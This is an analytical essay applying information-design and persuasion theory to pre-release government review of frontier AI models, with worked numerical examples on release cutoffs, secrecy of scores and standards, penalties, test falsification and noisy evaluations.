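A risk-averse regulator would accept a more dangerous model to avoid the uncertainty, so it names a higher score. A risk-averse developer would accept a weaker model, so it names a lower one. If the regulator's answer is higher than the developer's, the evidence favors an interval. If it is lower, the evidence favors a tail. A curve can bend differently in different places, so it helps to ask again with closer pairs, such as 0.2 and 0.4 or 0.6 and 0.8.

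A regulator with a fixed limit of 0.6 can't answer the original question, because no guaranteed score lies halfway between acceptable and unacceptable. It should instead say how many breaches of 0.05 would be as bad as one of 0.3, whether it would tolerate any breach at all, and how it counts the harm from delaying a useful model. A developer should say how much of its wealth depends on the release, whether it is ahead of its rivals or behind them, and which damages it would never have to pay.

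Both sides may slant their answers if they expect to bargain over the rule, so it helps to compare those answers with their past actions. A developer that calls itself cautious but lobbies for a low liability cap probably has a more convex payoff than it admits. An agency that says large breaches are much worse than small ones, but fines companies the same amount for both, behaves like a regulator with a fixed limit.

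## Who sets the rule, who sees the result and who is bound

The bends in the two payoff curves determine whether the best rule is an interval or a tail. How many models are released under it and which side gains depend instead on who chooses the cutoffs, who learns the score, and whether anyone can back out afterwards.

The interval example shows how much this matters. Every score x from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If a model is released, the developer's payoff is u(x) = x − 0.5 and the regulator's is v(x) = 0.36 − x². The developer therefore gains from releasing models that score above 0.5, and the regulator gains from the release of models that score below 0.6.

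| Arrangement | Models released | Developer's expected payoff | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sets the rule, neither side sees the score | 0.229 to 0.906 | 0.0455 | 0 |
| Regulator sets the rule, neither side sees the score | 0.168 to 0.832 | 0 | 0.0486 |
| Both sides see the score, and either can refuse | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0050 | 0.0057 |
| Only the developer sees the score, and it can't prove it | none | 0 | 0 |

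With the same two curves, the share of models that reach the market ranges from 68 percent to zero.

### Changing who sets the rule

A rule is blind if neither side sees the score before the release. The previous sections derived the developer's blind rule. For the regulator's blind rule, the roles are swapped, so the regulator picks the release set it likes best and the developer only has to break even on average. If μ is the weight on u(x) needed to secure the developer's consent, the combined score is now v(x) + μu(x).

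```
0.36 − x² + μ(x − 0.5) = 0  at the cutoffs a and b
so                    a + b = μ
and                      ab = 0.5μ − 0.36

developer breaks even:  a + b = 1
```

This gives μ = 1 and ab = 0.14, so the cutoffs are about 0.168 and 0.832.

Dividing v + μu by μ gives u + v/μ, which is the earlier formula for h with η = 1/μ. The regulator's blind rule therefore has the same kind of shape as the developer's, with different cutoffs. A regulator can also choose a tail rule. In the tail example, with u(x) = x² − 0.4 and v(x) = 0.52 − x, a regulator setting the rule would release models with x below about 0.154 or above about 0.874, and would expect to gain 0.0157. It would accept the release of the dangerous models because only they can offset the developer's losses from releasing the weak ones.

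The two sides could also split the gains. In the interval example, a blind rule that releases models scoring from 0.20 to 0.87 is worth about 0.024 to each side, more than four times what either gets when both see the score. A regulator can therefore benefit from not seeing the score, but only if it helps set the cutoffs.

### Changing who sees the score

When both sides see the score, each refuses the releases it dislikes. Under the developer's blind rule, 45 percent of released models score above 0.6, and the regulator would have refused all of them. Another 40 percent score below 0.5, and the developer would have dropped those. Only models scoring from 0.5 to 0.6 would still be released.

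The result is even worse when only the developer knows the model's score and can't prove it. The developer proposes every model above 0.5, and the regulator rejects them all because it expects to lose 0.223 on the average proposal. If the developer could prove the score, the narrow band would return. A developer with a model at 0.55 would show its score, and the regulator would assume that any developer who stayed silent had a higher one.

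The same thing happens in reverse if only the regulator knows the score. The regulator clears models that score below 0.6, but the developer loses 0.2 on average on those models, so it doesn't launch any of them. In this example, both sides prefer that they both know the score than that only one of them does.

If both sides can see the score in the tail example, no model is released, because none benefits both. A tail rule thus depends on keeping the score from the regulator or removing its right to refuse. The developer must not act on the score either, because it would not launch a model it knew had scored 0.1, and only the dangerous models would be left to release.

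### Restricting information or restricting choice

A blind rule works by limiting what the developer and regulator know. A law could instead oblige the developer to launch every model in the release set and the regulator to approve it, in which case it would not matter who had seen the score.

Milder restrictions on choice aren't interchangeable with secrecy. In *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) compare controlling what a decision maker knows with controlling which options the decision maker has. They prove that any problem of one kind can be translated into a problem of the other, but the translation changes the payoffs. If the payoffs stay the same, the two kinds of control generally lead to different outcomes.

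In the example, a person wants to name a number as close as possible to an unknown x between 0 and 1. If the person learns only whether x is above 1/3, they answer 2/3 if it is and 1/6 if it isn't, the midpoints of the two ranges. If they learn x exactly but may answer only 1/6 or 2/3, they switch from 1/6 to 2/3 at 5/12, halfway between the two answers. When x is 0.4, the person therefore answers 2/3 if they know only that x is above 1/3, but 1/6 if they know x exactly.

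Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk also study a regulator that caps the price charged by a monopolist whose costs it doesn't know. With a linear demand curve and a single-peaked distribution of costs, the best cap is higher if the monopolist can leave the market, because the regulator doesn't want to drive it out. In the release example, letting the developer opt out lowers the limit instead. A regulator setting a blind rule allows models up to 0.832, but only to compensate the developer for launching unprofitable ones. If the developer can see its scores and skip those launches, the regulator has no reason to go above 0.6.

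### Why blind rules are hard to achieve for AI

AI developers usually know how capable their models are, because they test them throughout development. The Center for American Progress quotes a June 2026 passage in which OpenAI wrote that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before launching GPT-5.6. OpenAI had almost certainly measured those capabilities before it previewed them.

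It is also hard to make a developer release a model that will lose money. The text of Executive Order 14409 printed in the Federal Register does not require a developer to launch. In principle, the developer could post a deposit that it forfeits if it doesn't release a model that passes. At a score of 0.229, the developer loses 0.271 by launching, so the deposit would have to be at least that large, or about six times the developer's expected gain from the whole rule. Even then, the developer could launch the model in name only, at a price nobody would pay.

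Officials are unlikely to stay ignorant either, because the order gives them 30 days of access, which is enough time to test a model. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the government may know an official score that the developer doesn't. Under pooled approval, by contrast, the regulator learns only that the model passed. Since developers have their own tests, American practice is probably closest to the row of the table in which both sides see the score.

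It is also unclear what would hold the government to a bargain. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict AI models, subject to mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly an override by Congress. These limits would make it harder for officials to reverse an approval, but wouldn't commit them in advance to approving every model in an agreed release set.

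### An evaluator that reports only pass or fail

An outside evaluator could supply some of the missing commitment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess frontier models for cleared federal agencies, which would still make the final decision. It objects that the director of the National Security Agency now both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The research centers don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities and defense contracts.

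Suppose that such an evaluator told the regulator only whether a model had passed. If the developer really didn't know its own score, this would make the blind rule from 0.229 to 0.906 possible. If the developer had run its own tests, it would launch only models above 0.5, so the regulator would have to break even over a range from 0.5 to some upper cutoff b:

```
0.36(b − 0.5) = (b³ − 0.125) / 3
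so  b² + 0.5b + 0.25 = 1.08
and b ≈ 0.695
```

Passing models from 0.5 to 0.695 is worth about 0.019 to the developer. That is less than half of what it gets under the blind rule, but nearly four times what it gets when the regulator sees the score.

The regulator gains nothing when the evaluator withholds the score from the developer. Once the developer knows its score, the best range for the regulator is 0.5 to 0.6, the same range it would get by looking at the scores itself. The regulator does benefit from the evaluator's honesty, because it might otherwise have to rely on a developer whose word it can't trust. In the tail example, no pass mark would help the regulator, because it loses on every model that an informed developer would want to launch.

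Another argument for secrecy, which Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* grants, is that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a weaker reason to hide the score from the officials who make the decision, since they can hold clearances.

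The same article objects that companies will presumably learn their own scores while the public learns nothing, and that a model's developers may not find out its score if they lack a security clearance. Concealing scores also causes a problem after release. The executive order sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, and the people running it would want to know whether a newly approved model had scored 0.3 or 0.9, which they could not tell from a pass alone.

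Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests a compromise in which officials would keep the tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they are under review. The regulator would still see the results, so this wouldn't create the conditions for a blind rule.

### How a developer can gain by learning less

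More information can hurt a developer that has to win somebody else's trust, although it normally can't hurt a single decision maker, who can always ignore it. The first corollary in Li and Xu's *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) is that the party running the test can do better by committing to a coarse test, even if an exact one is free.

In the interval example, a developer that learns its exact score but can't prove it ends up with nothing, while one that has bound itself to learn only pass or fail can expect 0.0455. Li and Xu use this difference to measure the value of being able to commit to a test.

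A developer can gain from knowing less even when its preferences and the regulator's aren't opposed. In the earlier safeguard example, where both sides want a high score, a developer that knew its exact score would propose releasing every model that scores above 0.3, and the regulator would refuse. If the developer learns only whether the score is above 0.4, it can expect a payoff of 0.24. That is more than the 0.165 it could expect if it could prove its exact score, because it could then release only models that score above 0.7.

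*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) reaches a related conclusion about an organization that designs an algorithm to make a public prediction. The organization then either acts on the prediction or hands the decision to an employee who has private information but different priorities. For example, a child protection agency might use an algorithm to score reports of abuse and let social workers decide the less clear cases. Xu finds that the most accurate algorithm may not be the best one. It can be better to give more information about one possibility and less about the other, and a rule that requires maximum accuracy can make some decisions worse than they would be without any algorithm. The employee has the final decision, much as the regulator does here, but the prediction is public and nobody lies about it, so the loss comes from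 how a person with different aims uses the information.

For AI, the difficulty is proving ignorance. A developer can show that it commissioned a coarse test, but it can't easily show that none of its engineers informally ran a finer one.

### Penalties that nobody has to pay

The second, equally counterintuitive corollary is that a developer may gain if releasing certain models becomes less profitable. Li and Xu give a numerical example, shown here on a scale from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely and their small number ε set to 0.1.

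The developer gains 1.2 from releasing any model that scores above 0.5 and loses 1 from releasing any that scores below. The regulator loses 1.1 from the release of any model above 0.5 and gains 1 from any below. The regulator consents only if the models that pass include more low scores than high ones. The models that fail then include more high scores than low ones, so a developer that sees a fail still wants to release and claims a pass. The regulator knows this and refuses every release.

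If the government fines the developer 0.4 for releasing any model above 0.75, the developer's gain from releasing such a model falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The developer can then offer a rule that passes models from 0.225 to 0.75.

| Result | Developer's expected payoff from release, no fine | Developer's expected payoff from release, with fine |
|---|---|---|
| Pass (0.225 to 0.75) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Fail (all other scores) | 0.075 | −0.025 |

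With the fine, the developer no longer wants to release a model that fails, so the regulator can trust a pass. The regulator breaks even, and the developer's expected payoff rises from zero to 0.025, or ε/4 in the general version. The developer never pays the fine, because it releases no model above 0.75.

A penalty also helps in the safeguard example with the strict regulator, who gains only from scores above 0.85. With a pass mark of 0.7, a fine of 0.05 for releasing a model that fails is just enough to deter the developer from doing so, and it raises the developer's expected payoff from zero to 0.165.

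A penalty can't hurt the developer if it applies only to models that the best rule would withhold anyway, but it often doesn't help either. It makes no difference to the blind rules in the interval and tail examples, because a developer that learned only that its model had failed wouldn't want to release it. If the developer knows its score, a penalty helps a lot in the interval example. A fine of 0.5 for releasing any model that scores above 0.695 would discourage those releases, and the regulator could then accept whatever the developer proposed. The developer's expected payoff would be 0.019, the same as with a pass-or-fail evaluator.

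Such bargains require that someone can find out the true score after the release, or at least recognize the harm that a high score causes, and that the developer can pay. The liability caps described earlier work against these bargains. If a developer wins a low cap, the regulator may stop believing its test reports.

### What a binding promise of honesty adds

In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, nobody needs such penalties, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender reports honestly.

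Their prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Similarly, suppose a developer gains the same amount from any release, whatever the model's score, while the regulator's payoff from releasing a model with score x is 0.30 − x². The regulator would lose 0.033 on average by approving every model, so without a test it approves none. If an honest test passes every model with a score up to about 0.949, the regulator is just willing to approve those that pass, and 95 percent of models are released. If the developer could lie about the result, the regulator would ignore its report and approve no models.

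Kamenica and Gentzkow prove two general properties of the sender's best test. When the decision maker takes the action the sender wants, it is typically only just willing to do so, as the regulator is after a pass. When it takes the action the sender likes least, it is certain to be right, as the regulator is when it refuses a model above 0.949. The second property doesn't carry over to the interval example, where the developer, unlike the prosecutor, doesn't want the same decision in every case. That developer's blind rule also withholds models below 0.229, which the regulator would have wanted released.

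With a known regulator, a promise of honesty matters when the developer would want to release even models that fail. In the interval and tail examples the promise adds nothing, because a developer that knows only that its model failed does not want to release it. In the safeguard example with the strict regulator, the promise is worth 0.165 to the developer, as much as the penalty. For the developer that wants every release, the entire gain depends on the promise.

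### When the tested party can falsify the input

Honest reporting doesn't help if someone has tampered with the thing being tested. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) gives the example of cars with defeat devices, which lower emissions during an official test but not on the road. The test result is reported truthfully, but it doesn't show what the car emits in normal driving.

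In the model, the regulator wants to approve compliant states, meaning those at or above zero, and reject the rest. The manufacturer always wants approval, which gives it a payoff of 1. It can secretly make a true state s look like another state t, but this reduces its payoff by an amount that rises with the distance between s and t and is scaled by a number γ.

The best test sets its official standard above the one the regulator cares about. Compliant manufacturers, which meet the regulator's standard, cheat to reach the official one if they fall short of it. Noncompliant manufacturers would have to cheat more, and the test gives them just enough chance of approval without cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. Perez-Richet and Skreta call the compliant manufacturers' cheating "productive falsification" because it helps the regulator tell the two groups apart. *Multi-dimensional Test Design*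 (2025) notes that, under this result, even a party that was qualified from the start must make an effort to win approval.

Perez-Richet and Skreta illustrate the test with an example in which states are spread evenly from −3 to 2 and faking an improvement of d costs γd/(1 + d). These assumptions imply the following results.

| Cost scale γ | Official standard | Approval chance if compliant | Approval chance just below zero | Regulator's expected payoff |
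|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 0.31 |
| 0 | none works | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At γ = 2, faking the step from 0 to 1 costs as much as approval is worth, so no noncompliant manufacturer tries it and the regulator makes no mistakes. When faking costs less, the regulator has to set the standard as high as it can and approve some bad cases. When faking costs even less, the regulator must also reject some good ones. If faking costs nothing, the test carries no information, and the regulator rejects everyone because the average state is below zero.

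Raising the cost of falsification never hurts the regulator, but it sometimes hurts the manufacturer. With these numbers, the manufacturer's expected payoff rises to about 0.20 at γ = 1.25, falls to 0.13 at γ = 1.5 and rises again to 0.28 at γ = 2. Between γ = 1.25 and γ = 1.5, higher costs mainly let the regulator approve fewer noncompliant cases. Above γ = 1.5, the official standard falls and compliant manufacturers don't need to falsify as much.

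In Li and Xu's model, the regulator can learn something from the developer's report even though lying costs the developer nothing. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, a test reveals nothing if the car manufacturer being tested can falsify it at no cost. The results differ because the tested parties want different things. Li and Xu's developer would lose money on some releases, so it has a reason to respect its own test. The manufacturer wants approval whatever the true state, so only the cost of cheating holds it back. A developer that profits from every release resembles the manufacturer.

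Detecting falsification helps most when cheating is easy. The regulator can then discount a good grade more heavily the more tampering it observes, which acts as an added penalty for cheating. This requires a test with more than two grades, so the argument for pass-or-fail reports doesn't extend to tests with detection. In the version without detection, a regulator that can commit to the test gains nothing by also promising to follow a particular approval rule.

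Regulators can't always do even that, particularly when testing continues over a long period. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer that keeps a worker on probation and decides at each moment whether to hire, fire or keep testing. A bad worker sees which test is coming and can pay to fake the evidence. The harder the employer tests, the more tempting it is to cheat, which limits how much any test can reveal. An employer that can't commit to its future actions mostly uses one-sided tests, each of which can produce either a pass that leads to hiring or a failure that leads to firing, but not both. An employer that can commit keeps the same test throughout, even when it is almost sure what kind of worker it has.

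## When the developer does not know the regulator's standard

In most of the examples so far, the developer knows the regulator's payoff curve when it chooses a release rule, but in the United States it may not. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), both the benchmark created under Executive Order 14409 and the score at which a model becomes covered are classified, and the government shares that score with developers only "as appropriate".

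The review framework might show what result would make officials object, but it is unpublished and the leaked details don't help much. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible. A developer may therefore discover the standard only after paying for nearly all of the work.

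### The dispute over secrecy

The secrecy has critics on both the left and the right. In September, 28 groups, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, signed a letter to the president, published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups accept that some parts may have to stay confidential, but want the government to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage.

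De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the most detailed list of what developers should know. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict whether its model will face review before the training run ends. Officials would have to state which kinds of capability trigger a review and how much evidence they need. Each review would end in one of five outcomes, ranging from approval to restriction under a named law, and the developer would get written reasons and a right of appeal. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. De Mooy cites export control as a precedent, because the government has for decades published cutoffs such as encryption key lengths while keeping its assessment methods classified.

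The government's reasons for keeping the framework secret have become more formal. In August, Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the government defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It withheld the framework on the grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege that protects internal deliberations. In its letter, the government warned that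 disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

That warning is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August, that the government need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. In Mitchell's article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute says there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works.

The regulator may also have little to publish. A column in Semafor argues that the science of AI safety is too young for a settled standard. If so, the regulator doesn't know its own standard either, and the theory below, which assumes it does, fits less well.

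### One test for an unknown regulator

Li and Xu give the regulator a private type, λ. The developer knows how likely each value of λ is, but not which one the regulator has. A regulator with a higher λ gains more from every release, so it is more lenient.

In the paper's simplest case, the developer and regulator have opposed preferences and linear payoffs. A model's label x is its value to the developer, and here it runs from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. The developer's payoff is u(x) = x, and the regulator's is v(x) = λ − x. The regulator accepts a pass if the average x among passing models is no higher than λ.

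Suppose every x is equally likely and there are two possible regulators, a lenient one with λ = 2/3 and a strict one with λ = 1/3. The developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it faces the strict one. It has two sensible thresholds to choose from:

| Models that pass | Share of all models | Average x | Who accepts | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | lenient only | 0.225 |
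| −1/3 to 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | both | 0.222 |

The developer narrowly prefers a threshold of 0 and risks a refusal. If the chance that the regulator is strict were above one in nine, the developer would choose −1/3, which would satisfy either kind of regulator.

Proposition 1 in the paper shows that the best single test in this straight-line case is a threshold whenever some possible regulator would accept releasing every model untested. With straight lines, only the share of models that pass and their average x matter. Of all release sets with a given average, the threshold passes the most models. For example, the sets from −1/3 to 1 and from 1/12 to 7/12 both have an average of 1/3, but the first, which is a threshold, passes two-thirds of models and the second only a quarter. A regulator that accepts one will accept the other, so the developer chooses the one that passes more.

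### How a menu makes regulators sort themselves

The developer can do better by offering a menu of tests. The regulator picks one before anyone runs it, and can still refuse the release if the model passes. In Li and Xu's example, the menu has a threshold test that passes models with x from 0 to 1 and an interval test that passes models with x from 1/12 to 7/12. If the regulator accepts every model that passes, its expected payoff is the share of models that pass times the difference between λ and their average x.

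| Test | Share passing | Average x | Lenient regulator's payoff | Strict regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 | −1/12 |
| 1/12 to 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 0 |

The strict regulator loses from the threshold test, so it chooses the interval test, which releases fewer models but safer ones on average. The lenient regulator chooses the threshold test. Both choices depend on the example's assumption that regulators break ties in the developer's favor. The lenient regulator gets 1/12 from either test, and the strict one gets zero whether it uses the interval test or refuses everything.

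Small changes to the tests remove the ties. Suppose the threshold test passes models from −0.02 to 1 and the interval test passes models from 0.07 to 0.57. The lenient regulator then gets 0.090 from the threshold test and 0.087 from the interval test, while the strict regulator gets −0.080 and 0.003. The lenient regulator now strictly prefers the threshold test, and the strict regulator strictly prefers the interval test. The developer expects about 0.233, compared with 0.225 from the best single test.

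Sorting works because a lenient regulator gains more from each extra release. A model with x = 1/3 is worth 1/3 to the lenient regulator and nothing to the strict one, so only the lenient one minds a test that passes few models. The interval has to be narrow for the same reason. If the developer knew it faced the strict regulator, it would pass everything from −1/3 to 1. But if that test were on the menu, the lenient regulator would choose it too, because it would get 2/9 instead of 1/12. The developer therefore gives up many releases under the strict regulator to keep better terms with the lenient one.

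The menu that Li and Xu call optimal when the strict type is rare enough is only approximately optimal. Lowering the threshold slightly below 0 barely reduces the developer's payoff, since models near 0 are worth almost nothing to it. The lenient regulator then likes the threshold test more, so the developer can widen the interval on the other test without making that regulator switch to it. With a 10 percent chance of a strict regulator, the best menu passes models from about −0.083 to 1 on the threshold test and from about −0.005 to 0.672 on the interval test. This raises the developer's expected payoff only from 0.2333 to 0.2347.

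### Why a menu may need a third test

For these straight-line payoffs, the best menu needs one threshold test and at most two interval tests, however many types of regulator there are (Theorem 5). The menu could be much longer if the developer had to report honestly. In Candogan and Strack's model, which includes that requirement, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of types.

Li and Xu use another example to show why two intervals may be necessary. In it, x is spread evenly from −1/3 to 2/3, and λ can be 7/24 (strict), 1/2 (moderate) or 2/3 (lenient). The lenient regulator is by far the most likely, so the menu includes a threshold test that passes everything above 0.

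For the strict regulator, the developer would like to add an interval test that passes 8/15 of models. But the models that failed this test would still be worth 1/42 to the developer on average, so it would want to release them and would falsely claim that they had passed. The regulator can believe the developer's claim only if the test passes at least 4/7 of models. The moderate regulator prefers this wider interval test to the threshold test, because it gets 0.119 from the interval test and 0.111 from the threshold test. The developer therefore adds an interval test that passes 13/21 of models, which the moderate regulator is willing to accept. This raises the developer's expected payoff from 0.167 to 0.190 when the regulator is moderate.

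### When every possible regulator is pessimistic

A regulator is pessimistic, in Li and Xu's terms, if it would reject a policy of releasing every model untested. With these payoffs, that means λ is below the average x of all models. If every possible regulator is pessimistic, the developer can't release anything, whatever test or menu it offers.

The reason is the one given earlier for straight-line payoffs. An honest test, whether offered alone or on a menu, has to pass models worth at least as much to the developer as the average model, so a pass is bad news for the regulator.

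This can block models that both sides would like. Suppose x is spread evenly from −0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.4, and λ is 1/3. Both sides gain from models with x between 0 and 1/3, which are about 28 percent of the total. But if the developer passed only those, the models that failed would be worth about 0.49 to it on average, and it would claim a pass for them too.

A regulator can become pessimistic without getting stricter. If λ stays at 1/3 while new models become more profitable and more dangerous, the average x eventually rises above 1/3 and the regulator stops accepting any test. An honest outside evaluator, a penalty for releasing failed models, or a curved payoff, as with the stricter regulator in the earlier interval example, could restore some releases.

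### Several regulators who must all agree

When all regulators must consent, the strictest one decides. Li and Xu show that the problem is then the same as with a single regulator who has the lowest λ in the group. Each added regulator makes it more likely that the group includes a strict one.

The table shows how large the effect is. It gives the developer's best single test when models are again spread evenly from −1 to 1 and each agency's λ is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

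| Number of agencies | Average λ of the strictest | Best cutoff | Chance that all accept | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −0.33 | 67% | 0.148 |
| 2 | 1/3 | −0.50 | 56% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 1/4 | −0.60 | 51% | 0.082 |

The cutoff falls because the developer makes the average passing model safer by adding weak models, without removing any dangerous ones. With three agencies, a model at x = 1 still passes, and only a refusal can stop it.

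The effect is smaller if the agencies think alike, and it disappears if all three always have the same λ. Axios reports that various administration officials, rather than a single office, take part in the review under the American framework. A developer should prepare for the strictest official's standard if each can block a release, but only the deciding official's standard matters if one person decides after hearing the others. Outsiders who haven't seen the framework can't tell which is the case.

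### Would a public authority choose from a menu?

A developer could in principle offer officials two evaluation plans and let them choose, but this is unlikely with a government for several reasons. For example, American officials can test the model themselves, and once they know x, they no longer need to choose between two ways of averaging over it.

Choosing from a menu also reveals whether the regulator is strict or lenient. That does no harm in a single deal, but a government reviews one model after another. An agency that chooses the threshold test today shows every developer that it is lenient, and the next developer can offer it worse terms. A lenient agency therefore has a reason to choose the interval test so that it looks strict. Officials would also have to explain in public why they had picked the test that is more dangerous on average. A choice between levels of access to a model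 would be easier to defend.

### What a published standard would change

If the regulator published its standard, the developer would not need to offer a menu. In the two-regulator example, the developer would offer the lenient regulator a threshold of 0 and the strict one a threshold of −1/3.

| What the developer can do | Share of models released if the regulator is strict | Developer's expected payoff |
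|---|---|---|
| Offer one test, standard unknown | none | 0.225 |
| Offer Li and Xu's menu, standard unknown | 25% | 0.233 |
| Offer one test, standard known | 67% | 0.247 |

The developer gets the whole gain, because it designs the tests and leaves the strict regulator just willing to accept. A lenient regulator can lose from publication. If strict regulators were common enough, a developer that didn't know λ would offer every regulator a test with its threshold at −1/3. A lenient regulator would get 2/9 from that test, but only 1/12 if the developer knew it was lenient.

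A lenient regulator therefore has a reason to keep its standard secret, or to announce a stricter one than it holds. Developers should discount an announcement that officials can quietly ignore. A published standard is more believable if a statute or formal rule binds the agency to it. In this model the developer has the power to set the release rule, and an agency that bound itself to a stricter standard would also gain some of that power.

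Publishing the standard also has practical drawbacks. De Mooy notes that developers can keep a training run just under a published compute limit, or make a model more capable afterwards with fine-tuning that uses little compute. A published capability cutoff is harder to evade if the test questions stay secret, but officials would have to update it as models and defenses change.

When a regulator doesn't publish its standard, developers must infer it from past decisions, and those are getting harder to study. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluation findings. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell strictness from favoritism. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. If officials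 refused a model with a risk score of 0.6 and approved a rival's with a score of 0.7, publishing the cutoff and the scores would reveal the unequal treatment.

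## Noisy evaluations and developers who choose whether to apply

So far, the test has measured x exactly, but a real test only samples what a model can do. A tester who tries a model on 10 computer systems learns roughly what share of all similar systems the model could break into, and another 10 systems might give a different estimate. In this section, x is the model's true result and y is its test score.

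The two sides must now judge a model by the average payoff among all models with the same score, y. These averages are U(y) for the developer and V(y) for the regulator.

In the interval example with the stricter regulator, u(x) = x − 0.5, v(x) = 0.30 − x² and every true result x is equally likely. Suppose a model breaks into 8 of 10 randomly chosen systems. Models with this score have an average true result of 0.75, not 0.8, because lucky weaker models outnumber unlucky stronger ones. The developer's average payoff is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.30, and the regulator's is −0.277 instead of −0.34. If the regulator knew that x was exactly 0.75, its payoff would be −0.263. The additional loss of 0.014 comes from uncertainty about x, because the regulator is risk-averse.

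The formula for the best rule still works with U and V in place of u and v. The combined score is H(y) = U(y) + ηV(y), the average of h(x) among models that score y. The rule releases a model when H(y) is at least zero.

### Why ordinary noise adds no cutoffs

*Strictly Speaking* (2026) notes that single crossing, the property of changing sign only once, can be lost when curves are added together. Averaging over noise can have the same effect, so the noise needs some structure to ensure that single crossing is preserved.

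The usual requirement is a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that for any two true results, a higher score always shifts the odds toward the higher result. Karlin and Rubin (1956) studied decisions based on such tests in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*.

For a rule with one cutoff, suppose h is negative for true results below some point c and positive above it. A higher score puts relatively more weight on true results above c. So if H is positive at one score, it stays positive at every higher score, which means H can change from negative to positive only once.

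Interval and tail rules have two cutoffs, so they need total positivity of order three, a stronger condition than the monotone likelihood ratio, which is total positivity of order two. A theorem of Karlin's, restated in *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021), shows that if the noise is totally positive of order k, averaging over the noise adds no sign changes to a curve that has at most k − 1. Normally distributed noise and the noise from counting successes in independent trials are totally positive of every order.

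Averaging can't reorder the signs either. *The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model* (2019), which uses the theorem to study interest rates, explains that some signs may drop out of the sequence, but the rest keep their order. For an interval rule, h goes from negative to positive to negative. Noise can reduce this to a single cutoff or to no release, but it can't produce a tail rule. A noisier test usually changes η, but under Li and Xu's conditions h has the same kind of shape for any η.

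The table shows what happens to the interval example above and to the earlier tail example, with u(x) = x² − 0.4 and v(x) = 0.52 − x, as the test gets smaller. "Some" means that the rule passes only a fraction of the models with that score. The rule sometimes has to do this here because a small test has few possible scores.

| Systems tested | Interval example: passing scores | Developer's expected payoff | Tail example: passing scores | Developer's expected payoff |
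|---|---|---|---|---|
| x known exactly | 0.306 to 0.758 | 0.0144 | below 0.131 or above 0.853 | 0.0158 |
| 100 | 31 to 75, some of 76 | 0.0136 | 0 to 12, 87 to 100, some of 86 | 0.0149 |
| 10 | 4 to 7, some of 3 | 0.0079 | 0, 10, some of 9 | 0.0089 |
| 4 | 2, some of 3 | 0.0027 | 4, most of 0 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | no profitable rule | 0 | no profitable rule | 0 |

A test on 100 systems reduces the developer's expected payoff by about 6 percent in both examples, and a test on 10 reduces it by almost half. With three systems, no bargain is possible, because the scores carry so little information that each one covers too mixed a group of models for either side to gain without the other losing.

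A narrow tail can also disappear while the other remains. Suppose a tail rule's lower part covers only models with a true result below 0.05. If the test uses three systems, models that score zero have an average true result of 0.20, so the score can't identify the weakest ones. The best rule may then release every model above a single cutoff.

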